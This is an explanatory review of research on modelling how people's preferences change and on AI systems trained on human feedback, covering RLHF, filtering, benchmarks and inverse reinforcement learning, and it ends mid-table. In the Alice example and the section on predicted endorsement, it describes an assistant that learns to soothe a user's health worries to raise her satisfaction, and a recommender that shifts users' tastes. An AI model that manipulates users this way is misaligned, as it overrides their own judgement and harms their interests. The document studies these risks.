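# Modelling how people's values change, and the risk of optimising for predicted endorsement

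## Changing values and learning from feedback

An AI system that learns from a person's feedback estimates what the person wants and acts on that estimate. People change, so last year's feedback may reflect wants they no longer have. A system that serves the same person for years therefore needs some account of how that person's values develop. Research on this problem draws on machine learning, psychology, economics and the philosophy of preference. Much of the worry is about a shortcut in which the system predicts what the person will later approve of and treats that prediction as what the person really wants.

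*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Perhaps several months later, she tells it to disregard all that and order fast food. What the assistant should do depends on why she is asking.

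She may be having a lapse. It is late, she is tired, and she still holds the view that led her to give the instruction. If so, she gave it for evenings like this one, and the assistant serves her by refusing, or at least by reminding her of the instruction and suggesting something else.

Or she may have thought it over and decided that the diet isn't worth the pleasure she gives up. In that case, refusing would hold her to a rule she no longer accepts, so the assistant should place the order and drop the rule.

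The remaining possibility is that the assistant changed her mind. In a second version of the story by Carroll and colleagues, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. It soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. Her request is sincere, but the assistant's conduct produced it, so it is poor evidence that fast food is what she wanted help with. Since simply obeying would complete the assistant's influence on her and simply refusing would override a wish she now has, it might be better for the assistant to stop the soothing, tell her about it, and ask her to choose again with the health facts in view.

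These changes can all look the same in the record, as an instruction followed by a contrary one. Asking Alice whether she has changed her mind is sensible and will often be enough. But a person may well say yes during a lapse, and so will a person whose worries the assistant has talked away. Asking can also shape people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences while answering. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when it was described in terms of survival rates rather than mortality rates, although the probabilities were identical.

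### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Alice preferring salad to a burger. Notions like "good" or "desired", by contrast, apply to one thing at a time. A value, such as caring about one's health, is more general, usually lasts longer, and underlies many particular preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe four layers that coexist in a person: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict. In this view, a lapse is a short-term want temporarily prevailing over the deeper layers without changing them.

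Machine learning also uses "value" in an unrelated sense, to mean a numerical estimate of future reward, and both senses often appear in the same paper.

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. Alice's original instruction expresses one, since she did not want her later cravings to decide what she eats. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that any science of how AI changes people has to cover meta-preferences, including "preference-change preferences". For example, someone might be happy for a dietitian to change their tastes but object to an advertiser doing so.

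The preference state, θ_t, is the hidden variable that determines how a person evaluates options at time t. Carroll and colleagues define their version broadly to include beliefs, moods and anything else that affects a person's evaluations, because existing methods of learning from people do not separate these from preferences themselves. The value-update process is the rule by which θ_t becomes θ_{t+1} in response to experience, reflection, other people or the system itself.

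A feedback history is the dated record of choices, ratings, corrections and remarks that a system learns from. In many deployed assistants, part of this record is very simple. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should forget, describes a store of short text statements about the user. The assistant extracts them after each turn or session and, in the simplest design, places all of them in front of every new query. If the store contains "avoids fast food" with no date or reason, it has lost much of what the assistant would need to interpret Alice's order.

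### How a system learns from comparisons

The best-known way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

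The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin and large when it trails.

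The policy then generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. It remains an established way to fit a model to preferences that nobody can write down as a rule.

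The formula does not include time, so the score r(x, y) is the same whether a person made the choice in January or in June. Suppose Alice compares salad with a burger 100 times before she changes her mind and picks the salad 80 times, then compares them 100 times afterwards and picks the burger 80 times. The best fit to all 200 choices gives the two meals equal scores, as if Alice had no preference, when in fact she preferred salad before the change and burgers after it.

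Developers make the same assumption, that preferences stay fixed, when they freeze the reward model and optimise against it, because the target is then whatever the raters liked at the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral Change or Noise?* that the standard way to build AI for moral decisions is to ask people for their preferences once. Lambert traces the assumption to reinforcement learning's origins in control problems, where a given action in a given state earns a fixed return, whereas human preferences "constantly drift". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a related assumption, that people are alike enough for one global objective to represent them all.

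This may do little harm in a general-purpose chatbot, because the average over many raters probably moves slowly and companies replace their models often. It matters more when a system follows one individual. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a step towards this. It trains a reward model that takes a user's stored memory as an input and learns whether, and how, the memory should affect the answer. This deals with differences between people, but a relevant memory can still be out of date.

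Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, model changing preferences by treating the agent's memory as a running estimate of a hidden preference state. They distinguish missing information, which the agent can detect and ask about, from outdated information, which leaves the agent "confidently wrong" with nothing to prompt a question. They prove that when preferences switch K times over T rounds, and the memory otherwise leaves no ambiguity, an agent that never learns from corrections given after it acts makes mistakes in proportion to T, while an agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes at most K mistakes.

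That result strongly supports listening to corrections, but it depends on each correction revealing the right action. Alice's fast-food order is also a correction, but whether it reveals the right action is unclear.

### Five reasons why feedback changes

Feedback from two dates can disagree for at least five reasons, and a change in values is only one of them.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
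| Noise | Alice picks one of two similar lunches, and picks the other when the assistant repeats the question |
| New information | She stops ordering a soup after learning how much salt it contains |
| Changed circumstances | She starts working nights, when only the burger place is open |
| Changed values | She comes to care more about long meals with friends than about her health in old age |
| Changed reporting | She likes her salads as much as ever but now gives four stars where she used to give five |

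People's answers are often noisy, even on high-stakes questions. Keswani and colleagues found that people choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney changed their answer 6–20% of the time when shown the same case again, so one reversal from Alice is very weak evidence that her values have changed.

Changed circumstances pose a different problem because people seldom announce them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions having broken a leg, without saying that they have stopped cycling. The paper's benchmark contains 400 such conflicts, buried in long chat histories, with three questions about each. The first is whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second assumes that it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the daily bike.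 The third is a request for help, such as a commute plan for the week, where a good answer has to allow for the broken leg. The best model evaluated got 55.2% right overall, and models often found the newer remark but failed to act on it. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Even a model with a perfect score could mistake a changed circumstance for a changed value. The user may love cycling as much as before the injury, in which case an assistant would be wrong to record that they had lost interest in bikes.

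Evidence of changed reporting comes from people who score an agent as it learns a game. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) hypothesises that evaluators reward the agent for trying early on and later expect results. It grouped stretches of play by how similar they looked and found that similar stretches often received different scores, most clearly in the longer tasks. Shifting standards would explain this, though noise would produce some of the same variation.

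The kinds are also easy to confuse. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Kate, whose agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. The next day it brings Coke, and Kate objects, preferring tea when sleepy. The day after, it brings tea, but Kate now wants coffee. The agent gets the same complaint about the wrong drink both times, although the first objection concerns a context it had missed and the second reflects a real shift in taste.

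A lapse like Alice's does not fit neatly into the table. If her cravings come at random, it resembles noise, and if they come after every late shift, it is closer to a change of circumstances. Carroll and colleagues are inclined not to count a new belief or a full stomach as a change in what a person fundamentally wants. But they expect that designers will have to treat some of these factors as part of preferences anyway, because separating them completely is too difficult and itself requires judgements about what should count. Naming the kind of change also does not identify its cause. The assistant could have influenced Alice's information, values or ratings through what it chose to tell her and how it asked.

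### Endorsement, and the dilemma

One way to address these difficulties is to consider what a person endorses, meaning what they approve of on consideration, rather than their single choices. Actual endorsement is approval the person gives, as when Alice thinks about it and says she is glad she dropped the diet. Predicted endorsement is a system's estimate of the approval she would give later, or under stated conditions, used instead of asking her. Idealised endorsement is what she would approve of if she were better informed, more reflective or otherwise improved, though philosophers disagree about which improvements count.

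Optimising for predicted endorsement is appealing when a system's feedback is getting old. It seems to let designers avoid choosing between Alice's past and present values, because the system can aim for what it predicts she will endorse later.

The alternative, ignoring change, is plainly bad. If Alice has really changed her mind, an assistant that keeps to her first instruction is acting on preferences she no longer holds. It may also cause lock-in, where present values become entrenched against later legitimate change, by steering her away from things that might have led her to reconsider. Collecting new feedback now and then only partly solves this. Carroll and colleagues point out that people whom a system has locked in may state the same preference again.

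But a system that models change has to estimate how θ_{t+1} depends on θ_t and on what happens to Alice in between, including the assistant's own messages. A good enough model will therefore predict that soothing her worries leaves her content with fast food. Designers could use that knowledge to keep such messages out, but a system needs the same knowledge to bring the change about. If its reward is Alice's later approval, training will favour the messages that produce that approval.

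## Inferring how a person's values change from their feedback

A system can use a state-space model to estimate how Alice's preferences depend on her past and on what happens to her. One part of the model describes how her hidden preference state changes, and the other describes how that state affects her feedback.

The part for change is a transition rule:

θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, e_t, a_t) + noise.

Here e_t is an event in the person's life, such as a new job, and a_t is what the system does in the meantime, such as sending a reassuring message. The function f is the value-update process, and the noise stands for changes that f does not explain. If there are only a few possible preference states, such as "prefers salads" and "prefers burgers", f becomes a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another.

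The part for feedback is a choice model. For comparisons, it can be the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF, except that the score now depends on the preference state at the time:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ at time t) = σ(r(x, y₁; θ_t) − r(x, y₂; θ_t)).

With more than two options, the usual extension is the logit or softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For Alice's 200 choices between salads and burgers, a model with one switch halfway would score salads about 1.4 points above burgers before the switch and about 1.4 points below them after it. These scores match her picking salads 80 times in the first 100 choices and burgers 80 times in the last 100, whereas the model without dates showed no preference.

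Other kinds of feedback need their own choice models. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people gave a robot. They assumed that a person who steps in prefers the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned. They also drew comparisons from before the correction, for example by assuming that the robot's behaviour looks worse and worse to people until they intervene. Comparisons with the planned movement were especially good for inferring the person's goal, while comparisons from before the correction did well at forecasting corrections. So when Alice interrupts an assistant, the timing can be informative too, and a record of only her final instruction omits it.

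### Predict, observe, update

Because θ_t is hidden, the system keeps a belief about it, which is a probability for each possible preference state. Updating this belief over time is called filtering, and each round has three steps.

1. **Predict.** Before any new feedback arrives, the system works out where the preference state may have moved. For each possible new state θ′, it adds up the ways of getting there: b⁻(θ′) = Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, e_t, a_t) b(θ).
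2. **Observe.** The person makes a choice, gives a rating or corrects something. Call this feedback y.
3. **Update.** The system multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of seeing y in that state, and rescales so that the results sum to one: b(θ′) ∝ P(y | θ′) b⁻(θ′).

The predict step matters even when no feedback arrives. Suppose an assistant is certain in early June that Alice prefers salads, and its transition rule gives her a 1% chance per day of switching permanently to burgers. After thirty days without feedback, it should be about 74% confident that she still prefers salads. An assistant that stores "prefers salads" as a plain fact has no predict step, so it stays certain however much time passes.

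Now suppose Alice starts a new job. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people in *HorizonBench* and found that 17.5% of the events they had planned came with large shifts in several related preferences. This is the best available figure for roughly how often events like a new job change people, so we can use 0.175 as the probability that the job has switched Alice from salads to burgers. Suppose also that she picks a burger with probability 0.8 if she has switched and 0.2 if she hasn't.

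She picks a burger. The probability that she switched and picked a burger is 0.175 × 0.8 = 0.14, and the probability that she didn't switch but picked one is 0.825 × 0.2 = 0.165. The belief that she switched is therefore 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.165), or about 0.46. A second burger raises it to about 0.77, and a third to about 0.93. If her second pick is a salad instead, the belief returns to 0.175, because with these numbers the evidence from one salad exactly cancels the evidence from one burger.

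The answer depends heavily on the system's starting assumptions. If it had put the chance of a switch at 2%, two burgers would raise the estimate only to about 25%. If Alice were less consistent, picking her preferred meal 60% of the time, two burgers would raise the estimate from 17.5% to about 32%. The starting figure of 17.5% is also only a stand-in, because it describes groups of related preferences rather than any single preference.

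Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, prove that once a system using this kind of filter has the correct belief, the rest of the feedback history can't improve its choices. But the proof assumes that the system's transition rule and choice model are right. Designers who may later want to revise either have good reason to keep the dated record, because they can't tell from the belief alone where the old model went wrong.

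In Bui and Huynh's set-up, as in many models of changing preferences, preferences also drift independently of what the system does, so the transition rule leaves out the system's action, a_t. Such a model may follow Alice's choices closely. But if the assistant's soothing messages moved her towards fast food, the change will appear in the model as her own drift or as the result of some event in her life. Accurate tracking is therefore not evidence that the system hasn't influenced her.

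### Different assumptions about how people change

Models differ mostly in f. The same few observations can support quite different conclusions, depending on the kind of change that designers build into the model.

| Kind of model | A likely reading of three burger orders in the month after Alice starts a new job |
|---|---|
| Drifting parameters | Her liking for burgers has risen a little and may go on rising |
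| Abrupt switches | She probably switched around the time of the first order |
| Event-driven change | The job probably changed several of her preferences, including lunch |
| Psychological dynamics | Repeated burger suggestions made burgers more appealing, and the effect may wear off |
| Changing goals | Convenience currently outweighs health for her |
| A person who is learning | She always wanted a quick, filling lunch and has now found one |

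In a drift model, a person's preferences change constantly in small steps, often as a random walk in which each step is independent of the last. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses a drifting set of weights to personalise summaries of product reviews. A shopper might put 0.7 on durability and 0.3 on price. After each summary, the system raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasised if the shopper rated it above their usual level, and lowers them if the rating was below. Comparing ratings with the shopper's usual level gives some protection against mistaking a harsher rater for someone with new tastes. The paper measures total drift by adding up the absolute changes in all the weights, so a complete move from price to durability counts as 2, whether it takes a day or a year.

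A switch model holds preferences constant for a period and then allows them to change abruptly. It suits a person who becomes a vegetarian overnight. A drift model would lag behind in that case, treating the first meatless meals as a slight loss of interest in meat, but it is the more natural choice for gradual change.

It is hard to infer changing values from feedback without assuming something about how they change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that many different rewards can account for the same behaviour even when rewards stay fixed. If rewards may change at any time, this ambiguity can arise at every step. Earlier methods assumed a particular form of drift or a known number of distinct periods. The paper's algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest switches. This is a sensible simplicity rule, but people's values may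 change more often than it assumes.

In Li and colleagues' model, a life event changes a connected group of preferences and leaves the rest alone. For example, a change in diet can affect which restaurants a person likes, which in turn affects their plans with friends. A system using this model can anticipate a change before it has data on any new choices. However, it needs to know which events matter and in which direction they shift preferences, and people may respond to the same event in opposite ways.

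In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that models of how recommendations change people should start from effects psychologists have already documented. They turn three such effects into transition rules. In these rules, θ_t stands for the person's tastes, v_t for the features of the recommended item, and γ for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of change.

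- *Mere exposure*, or liking things more because they are familiar: θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(v_t − θ_t). With γ = 0.1, each recommendation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the person's tastes and the item, so ten recommendations of the same item close about 65% of it.
- *Operant conditioning*, or learning from good and bad surprises: tastes move towards an item that turned out better than the person's recent average and away from one that turned out worse. Bigger surprises cause bigger moves.
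- *Hedonic adaptation*, or returning to normal: θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(θ̄ − θ_t), where θ̄ is a fixed baseline. The recommended item does not appear in this rule at all.

Experiments support these effects. In one study that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional viewing of a fictitious product raised ratings of its proportions by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. In another study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

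Curmei and colleagues simulated how a person's tastes change under each of the three rules when a recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating. Under mere exposure, tastes settled on whichever item the recommender kept showing. Under operant conditioning, enthusiasm for an item grew until the item could no longer exceed expectations, then collapsed into boredom, and the cycle began again with another item. Under hedonic adaptation alone, tastes returned to the baseline whatever the recommender did. If recommendations stop, tastes stay where the last one left them under mere exposure, while adaptation gradually undoes the change.

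Curmei and colleagues did not test these predictions on data from a deployed recommender. They know of no psychological evidence for the cycles of enthusiasm and boredom, and suggest that these may reveal a flaw in their formula. So the rules are better regarded as hypotheses about f than as measurements of it. Their advantage over the other models is that they include the system's action, which at least makes the system's influence visible. Curmei and colleagues showed why this matters with a recommender that shows only items in the direction the person's tastes have just moved. It was designed to shift users' tastes, and by doing so it beat a standard method on both engagement and variety of content in simulations of users subject to mere exposure.

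**Changing goals.** Some methods start from behaviour instead of explicit feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what someone does to the rewards that would explain it, usually on the assumption that those rewards stay the same. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let them vary. They describe an animal's reward at location s as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a fixed value:

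r_t(s) = α_{1,t} u₁(s) + α_{2,t} u₂(s) + …

The maps u stay fixed, while the weights α follow a random walk. A softmax rule connects rewards to behaviour, so the animal usually moves in the direction with the highest expected reward over time.

They applied the method to mice exploring a maze with 127 junctions and end points. For thirsty mice, it found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. Water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For mice that were not thirsty, it found a map that rewarded leaving home and exploring. In both groups, the method predicted unseen trips much better than methods with fixed rewards did.

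This is good evidence that letting goals vary can explain behaviour that a fixed goal cannot. The method transfers less easily to a person's values. It needed more than a hundred trips, and Ashwood and colleagues grouped similar trips so that they could treat the weights as following the same course each time. Alice starts her new job only once, so there are no repeated observations to group. A mouse that has drunk enough also hasn't changed its values in any deep sense, so a similar model of Alice might capture her hunger during the day but miss what she cares about from year to year.

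*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces the smooth movement of weights in earlier work with jumps between separate reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds that animals' decisions depend partly on what they did before. For people, this would cover habits. Alice may order a burger today mainly because she ordered one yesterday, and a model that doesn't account for habits would wrongly attribute the order to a liking for burgers.

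A person's choices can also change steadily while their values stay the same, because the person is learning. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) ask in *Learning from a Learner* what an observer can infer from watching someone who is still getting better at a task. In their example, a person watches a friend learn an unfamiliar board game and tries to work out the rules from the friend's progress.

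They assume that at each stage the learner estimates how much long-run reward each action would bring under their current way of playing. The learner then makes the more promising actions more likely, again by a softmax rule. An observer who knows two successive ways of playing, and how the game responds to moves, can work backwards to the reward. More than one reward fits, but the same behaviour is best under all of them.

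In a small grid world, the learner scored −19.7 when moving at random and 0.72 after improving once. Jacq and colleagues inferred a reward from those two stages and trained an agent on it, which scored 5.68, the best possible score. In a more realistic test, the observer saw only samples of behaviour from learners that used four different methods of improving. The observer outscored the learner in three cases and did slightly worse in the fourth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* develops the idea for learners that adjust their behaviour in small steps, each in the direction that improves it fastest.

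Jacq and colleagues' work matters for interpreting feedback histories because it offers another explanation for changing choices. If Alice's lunches change from week to week while she tries out the places near her new office, a drift model will infer changing preferences, while their approach would infer one stable preference that she is learning to satisfy. However, their approach assumes that she is improving by her own standards, which is in doubt when the change might be a lapse.

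### How much history to use

A system that doesn't run a full filter can learn from only the most recent L pieces of feedback. Choosing L is difficult because five choices are too few to reveal much about Alice, while a thousand may include some she made when she wanted something else.

Bui and Huynh give a bound that captures this trade-off. Leaving out constants, the error in the estimated preference is at most

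A/√L + ρL.

The first term is ordinary statistical error. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations averaged, and A is larger when each observation is less informative. The second term is staleness. If preferences can move by at most about ρ at each step, an observation from ten steps ago can be out of date by about 10ρ. The average staleness in the window therefore grows in proportion to the window's length.

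To find the best length, differentiate the bound with respect to L and set the result to zero:

−½ A L^(−3/2) + ρ = 0, so L = (A/2ρ)^(2/3).

The best window length is thus of order (A/ρ)^(2/3). With A = 1 and ρ = 0.001, it is about 63 observations, and the bound on the error is about 0.19. Using the last 1,000 observations instead would raise the bound to about 1.03. If preferences drift eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter, about 16 observations, and even at that length the bound is twice as large as before.

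These numbers come from a bound, so the real error may be smaller. The result also assumes that the recent history contains enough information to identify the preference. Bui and Huynh tested their method on simulated robots and other control problems, not on people. Nobody has measured people's A and ρ for an assistant like Alice's.

The formula also assumes that preferences drift gradually at a steady rate. After an abrupt switch, the best window covers all the feedback since the switch, so no fixed length will work. Different preferences go out of date at different rates, so a window short enough for Alice's taste in lunches might discard years of evidence about her allergies.

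*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this last problem. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate, so a system should discard what it learned about length and keep what it learned about accuracy. PEARL chooses between candidate responses from language models and compares the person's rating of the chosen response with the rating it predicted. When the error is larger than usual for that person, PEARL lowers its certainty about only the features involved in the mistake. It then tries more varied responses until its predictions improve.

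The researchers tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, with artificially introduced preference changes. With moderate change, PEARL scored 4 points higher than always picking the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. With stable preferences, it did about as well as always picking the predicted best, so selective forgetting seems to do little harm when preferences don't change. The trigger is crude, though. It fires on about 40% of interactions, so it must often respond to ordinary noise. That is tolerable when the system responds by experimenting a bit more, but would be much less so if the system rewrote its account of someone's values each time.

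### Why a system needs feedback after it acts

All these methods need continued feedback. There is a simple proof of the earlier result by Liang and colleagues that an agent's mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds if it never learns from corrections after acting.

Imagine an agent that serves Alice food in two runs of 1,000 rounds. In one, she prefers salads throughout. In the other, she switches to burgers after round 500. The agent has an unambiguous record in memory that she prefers salads, so it doesn't ask before acting, and it never finds out how its actions turned out. It therefore sees the same things in both runs and must act the same way in both. If it keeps serving salads, it makes 500 mistakes in the second run, or 5,000 if the runs are ten times as long. An agent that accepts corrections makes one mistake after the switch and learns that Alice now prefers burgers.

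Asking beforehand solves a different problem, that some rounds are ambiguous, perhaps because the agent has never served Alice dinner before. Liang and colleagues prove that each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the remaining chance of error on such a round by m. If 100 of the 1,000 rounds are ambiguous, asking two questions with four answers each in each of those rounds would reduce the errors on them to roughly six. Three switches in preference would add about three more errors if the agent also learns from corrections.

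The proof assumes that the agent asks only when its memory leaves it uncertain. This fits an assistant that stores preferences as plain facts, but one with a predict step becomes less certain over time and will eventually have a reason to ask, even if it has made no mistake. Scheduled check-ins would work similarly. Both methods interrupt the person at times, but they can reveal a change before the assistant acts on an outdated preference, which matters if the action is hard to undo.

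### HorizonBench: remembering and tracking

Many current assistants have no explicit transition rule or belief. Designers give a language model the conversation history, or a memory extracted from it, and rely on the model to infer what the person wants now. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to measure how well this works.

Li and colleagues first needed to know how often ordinary events change what people want. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, rating 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale each time. Participants also named something new they intended to do before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This happened for 17.5% of the 470 events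 that took place and had complete ratings (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. Some of that movement may be noise or have other causes, so the figure does not show that the events changed people's preferences.

The benchmark itself uses simulated people. A program gives each of 360 users a set of preferences, invents life events that sometimes change several of those preferences, and has language models write six months of conversations consistent with them. Each event has a 15% chance of changing preferences, close to the human figure. When a change occurs, the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, which later conversations may or may not reveal.

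One simulated user owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, she asks for support after a breakup and responds well to comforting stories. Her restaurant then has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another describes an imagined scene of her walking to City Hall, a reply that would have suited her in September.

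Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer these changes, since it isn't obvious that a fire and an award should make someone prefer plans to stories. They gave three annotators 60 items, each with the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of the items, and all three did for 70%. People can therefore infer most of the answers, but a perfect score may not be a reasonable target.

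The full benchmark has 4,245 questions. Li and colleagues kept only those that five language models had answered incorrectly without the history. This makes the test hard and allows scores below the 20% expected from random guessing. Of the 25 models they tested on the full set, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%, and ten scored below 20%.

When a preference had changed, the old preference was usually one of the answer options. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers, the outdated answer would account for 25% of them. Its share was higher than 25% for all 25 models and averaged 29.2%. All 25 models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

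These differences are consistent but small. The models also did badly on unchanged preferences, so much of the difficulty lies in finding and using the right information in a history of about 4,300 turns. A version with shorter histories, in which the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, gives stronger evidence of a specific problem with updating. Models did slightly better on unchanged preferences there than in a comparable set of longer histories, but the gap between unchanged and changed preferences widened to 5.7 points, and models chose the outdated option in 47.7% of the errors.

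The models also made poor use of repeated evidence. A filter would assign the new preference a higher probability each time the user expressed it. Three language models wrote the conversation histories. In histories from two of them, accuracy was lower when the new preference appeared more often than the old one, and in histories from the third it was only slightly higher.

The 25 models are no longer the newest, so Li and colleagues ran a further test on GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, they kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later expressions of the new preference. This cut the typical history to about 5,300 tokens, or a few thousand words. Scores should have risen if the models' problem had been finding the relevant passages. Instead, they fell from 28.5% on the full history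 to 27.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 63.5% to 58.0% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Li and colleagues then added one sentence in which the user states the change. Accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words. The gains show that inferring the change from the event was a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong after being told the change.

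Memory aids did not improve accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with either the ten turns that a search method ranked as most relevant to the question or the ten most recent turns, and accuracy fell for all five models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on questions about changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% that a random selection of the same size would find, because a conversation about a restaurant fire, for example, shares few words with a request for confidence before a debate. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also scored lower when they took their own notes, with an instruction to record changed preferences, than when they read the selected conversations directly.

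In the state-space model, memory stores past observations, while tracking requires a transition rule, f, for how an event changes the preference state. Larger memories and better search supply more observations, but not this rule. A system can therefore have a perfect record of the fire, the award and the September conversation and still be unable to infer what the restaurant owner wants in December.

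A transition rule that infers change too readily would cause the opposite mistake. Changed preferences make up 59% of HorizonBench's questions, but in the human study more than four out of five events passed without a shift of the kind Li and colleagues counted. A model could improve its benchmark score by learning that award-winners like action plans, and then apply this to real people who still like stories. In the filtering example, news of the job alone raises the probability that Alice has switched to 0.175. That is far too low for an assistant to start ordering her burgers, but it is a good reason to ask what she'd like for lunch.

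## What a feedback history cannot reveal

A filter can interpret Alice's burger orders only because its designers assume that she usually picks the meal she prefers, and her choices can't confirm that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including their biases and mistakes. They prove that behaviour alone can't determine the goals and the planner separately.

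One of their examples is a poker player whose decision fits two opposite goals. She has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

In general, let π be what a person would do in every possible situation, R their goals, and p their planner. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. For any goals at all, some planner makes the explanation fit, namely one that ignores the goals and outputs π regardless. Alice's behaviour therefore fits all of these explanations:

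- She wants nothing, and acts as she does for no reason.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If an assistant knows nothing about her planner, then whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some goals that fit her behaviour.

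Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help here, although it often helps with similar problems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. An explanation in which a person wants exactly what she does needs only a description of her behaviour and a little extra code. A realistic explanation also has to specify her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. However, the claim that realistic explanations are longer rests on informal arguments, and program length depends partly on the programming language.

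People rule out the idea that Alice hates everything she orders by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It is harder to tell whether Alice still wants to eat well and is having a lapse or has changed her mind, because both explanations are sensible.

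### When values can change too

The problem gets worse when the goals can move. Suppose Alice's score for a salad, minus her score for a burger, is

lead = w × h − c + b.

Here w is how much she cares about health, h is how much healthier she believes the salad is, c is how much better the burger tastes to her, and b covers influences on her answer unrelated to the meals. At first w = 1, h = 2.8, c = 1.4 and b = 0, so the lead is 1.4 and she picks the salad about 80% of the time. Later she picks the burger 80% of the time, which requires a lead of −1.4.

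| Explanation | What has changed | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | She no longer cares about health (w = 0) | Order burgers |
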